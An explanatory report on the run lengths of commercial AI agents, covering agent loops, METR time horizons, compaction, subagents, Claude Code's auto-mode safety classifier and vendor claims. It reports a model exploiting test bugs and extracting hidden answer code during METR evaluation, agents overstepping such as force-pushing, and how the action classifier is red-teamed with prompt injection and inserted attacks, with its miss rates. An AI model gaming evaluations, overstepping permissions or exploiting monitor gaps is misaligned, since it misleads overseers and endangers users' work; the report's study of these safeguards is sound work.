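# How long commercial AI agents run, and what limits them, 2024 to 2026

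## What counts as the length of an agent's run?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. Early chat products answered one message, then waited for the next. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies began to sell agents that work for minutes or hours without another message from the user, often in the background. Some vendors describe runs that lasted weeks.

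A run is one stretch of such work, from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Its length affects what the work costs and how much can go wrong before anyone checks. Vendors advertise long runs and researchers measure run lengths in everyday use, but they do not always count the same thing. For example, an agent that "ran for six hours" may have worked the whole time or spent nearly all of it waiting.

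### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software that executes the model's requests and returns the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents this exchange for its Agent SDK, which developers can use to build the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code, into their own programs. The harness first sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls (such as requests to read a file or run a command), or both. The harness executes the calls and sends back the results, and the model replies again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. That reply is the final answer and ends the run.

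Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. In the first step, Claude runs the tests from the command line, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The fourth step is a short text reply reporting the fix. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

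This design doesn't fix the length of a run in advance. Asking which files are in a folder might take two or three steps, while reworking a module and its tests can take dozens of tool calls, because each result may lead to another call. Developers can cap the number of steps (a cap of two would have stopped the example before the edit). Without a cap, the loop continues until the model stops calling tools, and Anthropic warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long.

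Anthropic uses the word "turn" in two senses. Its developer documentation defines a turn as one pass through the loop, so the bug fix took four turns. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, counts everything between Claude starting work and stopping as one turn, so the same bug fix took only one. The SDK documentation also mixes the two senses. A passage on messages that arrive while the agent is busy refers to a turn that ends at the max-turns limit, which makes sense only if that turn is a whole run and the limit counts single passes. Anyone who took the study's turn durations for the length of a single pass, and multiplied by the number of passes, would overestimate the length of runs many times over. Using "step" for one pass and "run" for the whole stretch avoids the problem.

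### Five measures, and one session that pulls them apart

At least five quantities go by the name of run length.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Clock time from the start of the run to its end | Includes waiting, for instance for a person to approve an action |
| Active time | The part of elapsed time in which the model or its tools are working | A faster model shortens it without doing any less |
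| Steps | Passes through the loop | One step may read a single file, another may run an hour of tests |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes, in units of roughly a short word or part of one | Counts the same text again each time the model rereads it |
| Human time | How long a skilled person would need for the task | Describes the task and leaves out how long the agent worked |

A sample printout in Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, the Claude Code documentation page on tracking spending, shows how far two measures of a session's length can differ. The /usage command shows totals for the current session, which is the stored record of messages and tool calls and may span several runs. The sample session has an "API" duration of 6 minutes 20 seconds, which is 1.6% of its "wall" (elapsed) duration of 6 hours 33 minutes 10 seconds.

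The API figure probably measures the time spent on requests to the model. If so, it excludes the time that tools took on the user's own machine, and active time lies somewhere between the two durations. A long test suite would widen the gap, and so would a user who left the program open while away. The sample session changed no lines of code and produced little text, so an idle terminal is the likelier explanation. Either way, it would be wrong to cite this session as six and a half hours of autonomous work. This caution applies even more to always-on agents, which sit idle until an event or timer starts a run and can exist for months while working only a few minutes a day.

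The token counts in the sample are just as lopsided. The model wrote about 5,300 tokens and took in 1,200 tokens of fresh input. Another 50,000 went into a cache, which stores text the model has already processed, and 940,000 were read from it. Output was about half a percent of the roughly one million tokens, and the estimated total cost was $0.55.

The reason lies in the loop. Every step sends the accumulated conversation to the model again, including the files it has read and the output of every command. Suppose that each step adds g tokens to the conversation. The model then reads g tokens at the first step, 2g at the second, and so on, which over n steps comes to

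g × n(n + 1) / 2.

If each step adds 5,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, it reads 275,000 tokens over ten steps and 1,050,000 over twenty, nearly four times as many. Caching makes the rereading cheaper, but those tokens still count toward the total. Compaction interrupts the growth: when the conversation approaches the model's input limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. A token total is therefore a fair guide to how much computing a run used, but a poor guide to how long it lasted or how much it produced.

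### Human time: METR's horizon

The most widely quoted "hours" figure for AI agents, METR's 50% time horizon, belongs to the last row of the table. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

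METR first needs a human time for each task. For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where t is the human time and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the t at which the curve crosses one half, that is, where log t = a/b. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score.

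The "five-hour" horizon often cited in discussions of agents is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) raised that estimate from 289 to 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729) in January, when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long the agent runs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates, METR answers "No" to the question of whether the horizon is the time an agent can act autonomously. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, gives the same warning about its projections from METR's data, as does Anthropic in its usage study. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up.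 At four times human speed, an agent would finish a five-hour task in 75 minutes. METR doesn't publish agent times because they vary too much with the setup and with the company serving the model.

An agent may reliably complete some tasks near its horizon and fail at others, so the horizon is not a point at which it breaks down. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, done one after another, as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, so a model with a modest horizon could spend days working through short jobs.

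Current time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported in April that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results put little upper limit on its ability. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model on its page as of mid-August, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. An estimate above 16 hours therefore shows little more than that the horizon is longer than that.

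Cheating also makes the numbers harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs in the test or use forbidden shortcuts. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR has since revised its methods and published a new round of evaluations on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

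The human task times are uncertain too. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time the horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend looks more reliable than any single value.

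Even when time horizons are estimated correctly, equal proportional gains can represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

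### Agents working in parallel

The length of a run is harder to count when an agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. Several subagents can work at the same time. If a job has four independent parts that each need half an hour of an agent's work, one agent working alone takes two hours. Four subagents finish in a little over half an hour of elapsed time, but the total active time is still two hours, and probably more, because each subagent has to learn about the project and the parent agent has to divide the job and read the reports.

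Anthropic notes in its usage study that subagents lower measured run lengths for this reason, so a product's runs may appear to get shorter even as it does more in each one. Token counts can also leave out subagents. In Anthropic's kit, the "usage" field covers only the main agent's loop, and developers must read a different field to get the subagents' tokens.

In the largest runs, where many agents can work at once, the elapsed time can be far shorter than the total time the agents spend working. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. If 1,000 of them had worked throughout, they would have logged about 22 years of agent time. The actual total depends on how many were active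 at once and is probably far lower.

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers also don't show how long a single run lasts. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the company counts eight hours of continuous agent work as one "agent workday", and that daily use per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays. The higher figure is about 46 hours of work in a 24-hour day, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four at once. Six agents working for seven and a half hours each would produce roughly 46 hours of work, and so would ninety working for half an hour each. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to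 four hours, but that range measures human time, not how long the agents run.

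## What changed in the products so that agents could work for hours?

In principle, an agent's loop continues until the model stops calling tools. In early products, it often stopped sooner because the user's laptop went to sleep, the conversation outgrew the model's input limit, or the user didn't answer a permission prompt. Between 2024 and 2026, vendors removed these obstacles one by one. The table lists an early product for each change, though not always the first.

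| Design change | What used to end a run | Early product |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a whole task | The agent answered and waited for the next message | Devin, March 2024 |
| A cloud machine for the agent | The user's computer slept or lost its connection | Devin, March 2024; Codex, May 2025 |
| Compaction | The conversation filled the model's input limit | Claude Code, spring 2025 |
| Written progress notes | The agent lost track of its plan | Manus, March 2025 |
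| Subagents | Side work filled the main agent's conversation | Claude Code, July 2025 |
| A classifier in place of approval prompts | The agent waited for a click | Claude Code, March 2026 |
| Goal commands | The agent stopped before the job was done | Codex, April 2026 |
| Waking on events or schedules | Nothing happened until the user wrote again | ChatGPT, January 2025; Cursor, August 2026 |

### Handing over the task

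In a chat product, the model depends on the user to run its code and paste back any error before it can suggest a correction. Devin, a coding agent that the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024, ran and corrected its own code, using its own command line, editor and browser. Users could describe a task, do something else and read Devin's report later. That December, Cognition opened Devin to engineering teams, who could assign it work in the messaging service Slack.

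In May 2025, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Google's Jules came out within a week of each other, and all worked this way. A GitHub user, for instance, assigns the agent an entry from a project's list of bugs and requests. The agent puts its work into a pull request (a proposed change to the project) and asks the user to review it when the work is finished.

When users hand over a whole task, they check the work at the end instead of after every reply, and by then mistakes are harder to fix. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), from the maker of the Cursor code editor, explains that a user who trades short messages with an agent can correct it early, but an agent left alone may build an entire solution on one slightly wrong assumption. Cursor's long-running agents therefore propose a plan and wait for approval before they start. Some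 then worked for more than a day.

### A machine that stays on

An agent running on a laptop stops when the laptop sleeps or shuts down. The cloud agents of 2025 ran each task on its own isolated computer in a data centre, with a copy of the project on it, so the user could close the laptop without ending the run.

By 2026 vendors also rented this arrangement to developers who wanted to build their own agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* describes Claude Managed Agents, which entered public beta in April 2026. The service supplies the secure containers, permission systems and agent loops that teams previously had to build themselves. Its sessions can run for hours and keep their results if the connection drops. It charged $0.08 per session hour on top of token prices, and at launch everything ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. Pertschuk's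 *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, from September 2026, describes a different option from Cursor. Customers can run Cursor's agents on machines inside their own networks, close to internal services, and still start and manage them from Cursor.

Cloudflare, which hosts software on its own network, warns in its *Long-running agents* documentation that a crash or software update can interrupt an agent at any moment, even on a cloud machine. The agent then loses anything it held only in memory, including running timers and open network requests, but keeps what it wrote to its database. Developers therefore have the agent save checkpoints as it works. If it has gathered and saved the material for a task, for example, it can carry on from there after a restart.

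### Compaction and written notes

Compaction summarises older parts of a conversation so that a long run stays within the model's input limit. Claude Code has compacted conversations automatically since spring 2025. Codex also compacts automatically, and OpenAI says it can do so repeatedly, so the input limit no longer limits how long a run can last. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained to keep working across compactions.

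Compaction sometimes can't shrink a conversation enough, which Anthropic's documentation on goal commands lists among the errors that cancel a goal. A summary can also omit something the agent needs fifty steps later.

Compaction is now also used to reduce how much text the model must reprocess when a user returns to an idle conversation. On 14 October, Claude Code began compacting conversations of 200,000 tokens or more after about 54 minutes of inactivity, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). It does this just before the cache of already processed text expires, which happens after an hour. Without the summary, the user's next message after that would make the model process the entire conversation again.

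Written notes keep the plan outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it. Manus, a general-purpose agent launched in March 2025, kept a to-do file and ticked off items as it worked. In November 2025 Anthropic published a setup for coding projects that span many sessions. The first agent writes a list of features and a progress file, and each later agent reads them before starting and updates them before stopping. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends something similar. In its example of speeding up an online checkout, the user tells the agent to record after each attempt what it changed, what the benchmark showed and what to try next.

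In its experiments, Cursor repeatedly saw models that wrote good code forget the larger task, lose track of what they were doing or stop with the job half done. Notes address this problem. In response, Cursor combined a written plan with several agents that check each other's work.

### Subagents

Subagents let an agent work for longer before compaction by doing some of its reading in separate conversations. For example, an agent looking for where a program handles passwords may have to read forty files to find the two that matter, and all forty then take up room in its conversation. A subagent can do the search in its own conversation and report only the two file names, so the main agent's conversation grows more slowly. Claude Code has let users define their own specialised subagents since July 2025.

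If the main agent has to wait for each subagent, one slow job holds up everything else. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced subagents that can keep running after the main agent finishes and wake it later with their results (*Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point*, 2026). Cloudflare stops these subagents after 24 hours by default so that forgotten ones don't occupy slots forever. Claude Code's terminal version already ran subagents in the background. On 16 October, Anthropic made the desktop app and the extension for the VS Code editor always do the same, instead of letting Claude choose.

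It is now harder to tell when the work has ended. Since 30 September, pressing Stop in the VS Code extension has stopped only the main agent's current work. Its background agents keep running until they finish or the user stops them one by one.

### Approval prompts

A run also ends when the agent stops to ask a question. Until 2026, Claude Code by default required approval for each file write and each command. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) notes that this limited unattended work.

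Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two ways users could avoid permission prompts. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that needed new configuration for each added capability, or start the program with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which turned off every prompt. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode as a middle course, at first only for Team plans whose administrators approved it. By June, Anthropic also offered it as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026).

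Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the switch that day. Users who had pinned another default kept it, and those who had chosen one without pinning it might be asked once whether to change. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the extra tokens that auto mode uses.

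#### How the classifier decides

In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions before they happen. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) describes the August version, which applies the user's own rules first. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project then go ahead without review, since version control can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code bypass the classifier, such as permission to run everything in Python. In September Anthropic extended the review to read-only commands when the classifier runs on the company's servers.

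The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or replies, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds tool output, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

A fast first stage gives a yes or no on each action and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them. On real traffic, the first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second lowers the rate to 0.4%.

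When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Long runs therefore depend on a low rate of false alarms. If false alarms came at random, the first stage alone would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, while both stages together would take about 5,000.

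Once the session returns to manual approval, an unattended agent waits until someone comes back. Anthropic has been shortening some other waits. Since 23 September, if nobody answers a prompt about a dangerous file deletion within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion and suggests rewriting the command so the run can continue. A setting added on 6 November refuses any action that would otherwise wait for approval.

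#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that people had largely stopped reading the permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. Vonk notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. That comparison is stronger evidence but not conclusive, since a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a routine command.

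Many users had already weakened the checks, so for them auto mode added a safeguard. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules with the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study measured, and approving the command did no harm. Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode let through. About a tenth of the commands (110) got past both.

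Testers also became less attentive as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is strong evidence against relying on manual approval for long runs, which produce the most prompts. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment, and a developer might be more careful with a company's own database.

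Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* explains that a model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm scoring 7 or higher appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was still optional then, so its users may have differed from other users in their habits or work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't directly measure how common such harm is overall.

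Productivity was another reason. Anthropic says auto mode can work on large tasks for hours without interruption, according to Business Today's *Anthropic is making Claude Code more autonomous*. Team and Enterprise users who had it on produced about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the busiest developers were the most likely to turn it on.

#### The remaining risks

Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises people to keep reviewing changes to production systems and critical infrastructure themselves. It also acknowledges that people who did read every command lose some protection when they switch to auto mode.

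The classifier let through 17% of a set of 52 real cases in which the model had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when one user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated the request as consent to a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

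To test the classifier against deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial ones into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed the attacks to find gaps, so 7% isn't an estimate of what gets through in ordinary use. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Those attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the test left out the safeguards built into browser extensions.

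#### Extension to other plans

In August, auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or another company's cloud. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month, after giving administrators time to review it, but the change took about seven weeks. According to the release notes, it took effect on 25 September for customers on other companies' platforms and on 28 September for every plan and provider. As of early December 2026, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users and administrators can still set a different one.

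On 29 September, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for some sessions that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, including those on other companies' platforms. On 16 October, it returned these sessions to manual mode unless the developer asks for auto mode.

### Goal commands

An agent with permission to act still stops when it judges the work done, and it may be wrong. Before 30 April 2026, a user of Codex's command-line version typed a request, the agent carried it out and stopped, and the user typed another if the job was unfinished (Vaughan 2026, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*). The /goal command, which OpenAI introduced that day, lets the user set a condition for completion instead of typing repeated requests. It was experimental at first, and OpenAI later turned it on by default (Vaughan 2026, *Goal Mode*). Claude Code got its own /goal on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ,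 and Cursor followed in its 19 August release (Moore 2026, *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*).

One of OpenAI's example goals is to bring a checkout's response time below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests without breaking any tests. The agent must continue if it only gets the time down from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it gets below 120 but a test fails. Without a goal, it could have reported either result and stopped.

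The products differ in which model decides whether the goal is met. In Codex, the model doing the work marks the goal complete, and its instructions require it to check the result against test output, files or other evidence first. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation each time the agent would otherwise stop, and returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues working, with the second model's reason as guidance.

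A separate model is less biased toward calling the work finished, but Claude Code's evaluator can't run commands or open files. It relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a passing test suite. Codex can rerun the tests itself, but then the agent that did the work also decides whether it is finished.

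Both products have safeguards against endless loops. Codex stops continuing automatically after one continuation without a tool call. Claude Code returns control to the user after several rounds without tool use. It also cancels the goal on errors that only the user can fix, such as an empty credit balance, and retries up to three times after a dropped connection or an overloaded server. A Codex goal can have a budget, and an agent that reaches it is supposed to stop substantive work and summarise what remains. In Claude Code, a user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator has to judge whether that limit has been reached, as it does with the rest of the condition.

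A goal also keeps a run going while background work finishes. If a subagent or command delays the evaluation for 30 minutes, Claude Code reminds the agent to check whether the work is stuck. It sends a second reminder an hour later, then one every two hours. While the session is idle, it sends at most three reminders before waiting for the user.

Auto mode removes most of the permission prompts during a run, and /goal removes the need for a new message when it ends. In manual mode, an agent with a goal still stops to ask before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed.

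### Waking on events and schedules

Even with a goal, an agent needs someone to start its first run, but schedules removed that requirement for routine work. In January 2025 OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, so a user could ask for, say, a news summary every morning. Claude Code now has a /loop command that repeats work within a session, and "routines" that run in the cloud on a schedule.

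Event subscriptions let an agent resume work without a new request. Since August 2026, Cursor's cloud agents have been able to subscribe to a pull request, a Slack thread or a schedule, and they automatically subscribe to the pull requests they open. If automated tests later fail or another program comments on the code, the agent resumes work to address the problem or comment. A job that once ended when the agent submitted its code can now continue, with gaps, until the team accepts the change.

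Anthropic has also made one kind of loop less persistent. When Claude sets its own pace in /loop, it has to schedule its next wake-up before it finishes. If it didn't, Claude Code used to schedule one anyway, but since 6 November the loop ends unless the user restores the old behaviour.

### Why always-on agents are mostly asleep

An always-on agent combines these designs. It has a lasting identity and memory, and it can act at any time without a request from the user. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, a guide for developers published on 13 November 2026, explains that the agent seems always on to the user but sleeps most of the time. An event starts a run, and the agent completes its task and saves what it needs to remember. It then goes back to sleep and uses no tokens until the next event.

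An agent can stop running between tasks without losing its identity because its memory is kept in storage, and the harness loads it when there is something to do. Cloudflare's documentation describes an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". After an agent on Cloudflare's platform has been idle for about two minutes, the platform shuts down its process but keeps its database. The next message or alarm starts the agent again.

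A long-running agent is inactive most of the time because its work involves far more waiting than acting. Cloudflare estimates that a model's response takes seconds to minutes, while a person's approval takes hours to days and the next scheduled task may be months away. In Cloudflare's example, an agent manages a project for weeks or months. It checks deadlines every morning at nine and updates progress every 30 minutes, which makes 49 scheduled wake-ups a day. If each took ten seconds of work, the agent would be active for about eight minutes a day.

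For work that takes hours or days, Cloudflare advises developers to have the agent start the job elsewhere, sleep while the job runs, and wake when it finishes.

Cost is the main reason to build agents this way. An ordinary rented server costs the same even if the agent on it works only 1% of the time. If 10,000 agents built this way each worked 1% of the time, only about 100 would need computing power at any moment. The 1% figure is a hypothetical example from Cloudflare, which sells the service that makes this saving possible.

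Sleeping agents need a reliable way to wake up. If every source of events called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Anthropic's guide therefore puts an inbox between them, where events are stored until a separate program picks them up. Timers can also fail. In October, Anthropic withdrew a fix for Claude Code cloud sessions that stayed asleep after a restart erased their next wake-up. On 6 November, it added a warning that a loop's timer stops when its cloud machine does, and an offer to set up a loop that continues after the machine stops.

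## How long do vendors say their coding agents can run?

Cognition, the maker of Devin, bet from the start that agents should run in the cloud for hours at a time. The models weren't good enough for that in the company's first year, according to *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story about Cognition. In May 2025 Anthropic cited a seven-hour run in a model announcement, and in January 2026 Cursor described one that lasted close to a week.

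The table lists the main run lengths that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have advertised for coding. Nearly all describe one run, or a few that the company picked out. Only Cursor's "more than a day" describes what its agents commonly did.

| Announced | Model or product | Length | Task | Agents | What people did | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | Restructuring an open-source project | Not stated | Nothing reported during the run | Customer's account |
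| 15 Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | More than 7 hours | Unnamed "large, complex tasks" | Not stated | Left the agent to work independently | High value from testing |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | Chat application, according to press reports | Not stated | "Minimal oversight", according to Fortune | High value from testing |
| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | Unnamed | Not stated | Not stated | High value from testing |
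| 14 Jan 2026 | Cursor's research system | Close to a week | Web browser | Hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | Gave instructions at the start | Close to the system's record |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Cursor's research system | Over three weeks | Moving Cursor's own code to another framework | Not stated | Still had to review the result | One experiment |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "Days" | Two video games | Not stated | Sent generic follow-up prompts | Demonstration |
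| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | About 25 hours | Design tool | One | Wrote a detailed specification first | One test |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Cursor's long-running agents | 25, 30 and 36 hours | Login and permissions system, mobile app, chat platform | Several, checking each other | Approved a plan first | Selected examples |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Cursor's long-running agents | 52 hours | Unnamed, 151,000 lines of code | Several, checking each other | Did not have to "babysit" it | Customer's account |
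| 12 Feb 2026 | Cursor's long-running agents | More than a day | Various | Several, checking each other | Approved a plan first | Common in a preview |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 30 hours | Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 1,000 | Almost nothing after the start | One experiment |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Eight days | Prototype operating system | More than 1,000 | One engineer set the task | Demonstration |

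### Where the figures come from

The seven-hour figure for Claude Opus 4 came from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that tried the model on an open-source project. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives the length as seven hours, while Yusuke Kaji, who manages AI at Rakuten, said "nearly seven hours" in a testimonial for Anthropic. Four months later, Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported that Opus 4 could work alone for only seven hours, compared with 30 for Sonnet 4.5.

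Rakuten's 7-hour run came to be treated as Opus 4's limit, although it may have ended because the job was done. Nothing in Kaji's account suggests that the model would have failed on a longer job. The 30-hour figure comes from a different task at Anthropic, so comparing it with Rakuten's restructuring job can't show that the newer model can run four times as long.

In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the model "maintaining focus" for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step work, which could mean active time or elapsed time. The announcement doesn't name the task, but it quotes a customer who reported 30 hours or more of autonomous coding. Money.bg's *Водещият AI модел Claude вече "работи" като програмист по 30 часа*, a Bulgarian report that draws on The Verge, identifies one such task as a chat application similar to Slack, with about 11,000 lines of code.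 The model stopped when it had finished.

OpenAI's first two claims are just as hard to check. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reported that GPT-5-Codex had worked for more than seven hours at a time during testing. Two months later, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) raised the figure to more than 24 hours, again from internal tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* pointed out that OpenAI shared no details of those workloads. In the same passage as the 24-hour figure, OpenAI wrote that the model can work independently "for hours at a time", which is probably a better guide to what a customer should expect.

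The "days" for GPT-5.3-Codex may not describe a single run. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, the model built a racing game and a diving game over millions of tokens while OpenAI sent it follow-up prompts such as "improve the game", a job that goal commands later took over. OpenAI had chosen the prompts in advance and they contained no advice about the code, so the model still had to work out what to change. But if it stopped before each prompt, the days cover many runs.

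Cursor gives more detail about its long-running agents, including the task and duration of three runs. It also quotes Zack Jackson, an infrastructure architect at Rspack, which makes tools for web developers, as saying he could start a 52-hour task and come back to a pull request of 151,000 lines. Cursor's statement that agents "commonly ran for more than a day" is the closest the table comes to a typical run length. However, it describes a research preview in which people tried work that earlier agents couldn't do, and Cursor published no median.

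By November 2026 Anthropic was advertising runs lasting days without tying them to a particular job. Its product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the model can run ambiguous engineering work "for days" and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, based on Anthropic's own testing. The best-known example is an eight-day operating system project. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, one engineer set the task, and the resulting system starts up and works.

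Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, as suitable for "days-long" tasks. An outside tester with early access reported in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that the model would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. Both accounts could be true, since the tester may never have given it a job that needed days. But the dozen hours was a maximum, and the tester was looking for difficult things to try.

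### OpenAI's 25-hour test

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* gives the most detailed account of a long run by one agent. An OpenAI employee gave Codex an empty project and full access, and asked it to build a design tool. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex at "Extra High", a setting that makes it reason for longer. The employee chose a design tool because it combines a user interface, a data model and many unusual cases, so a poorly designed one soon breaks.

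Much of the human work came before the run started. A specification set out the goals, the constraints and the checks the finished product had to pass. Codex turned this into a plan with milestones small enough to complete one at a time, each with its own tests. A third file contained instructions to follow the plan, test after every milestone and fix any failure before moving on. Codex recorded its progress and decisions in a fourth file, so the employee could leave for hours and still find out what had happened.

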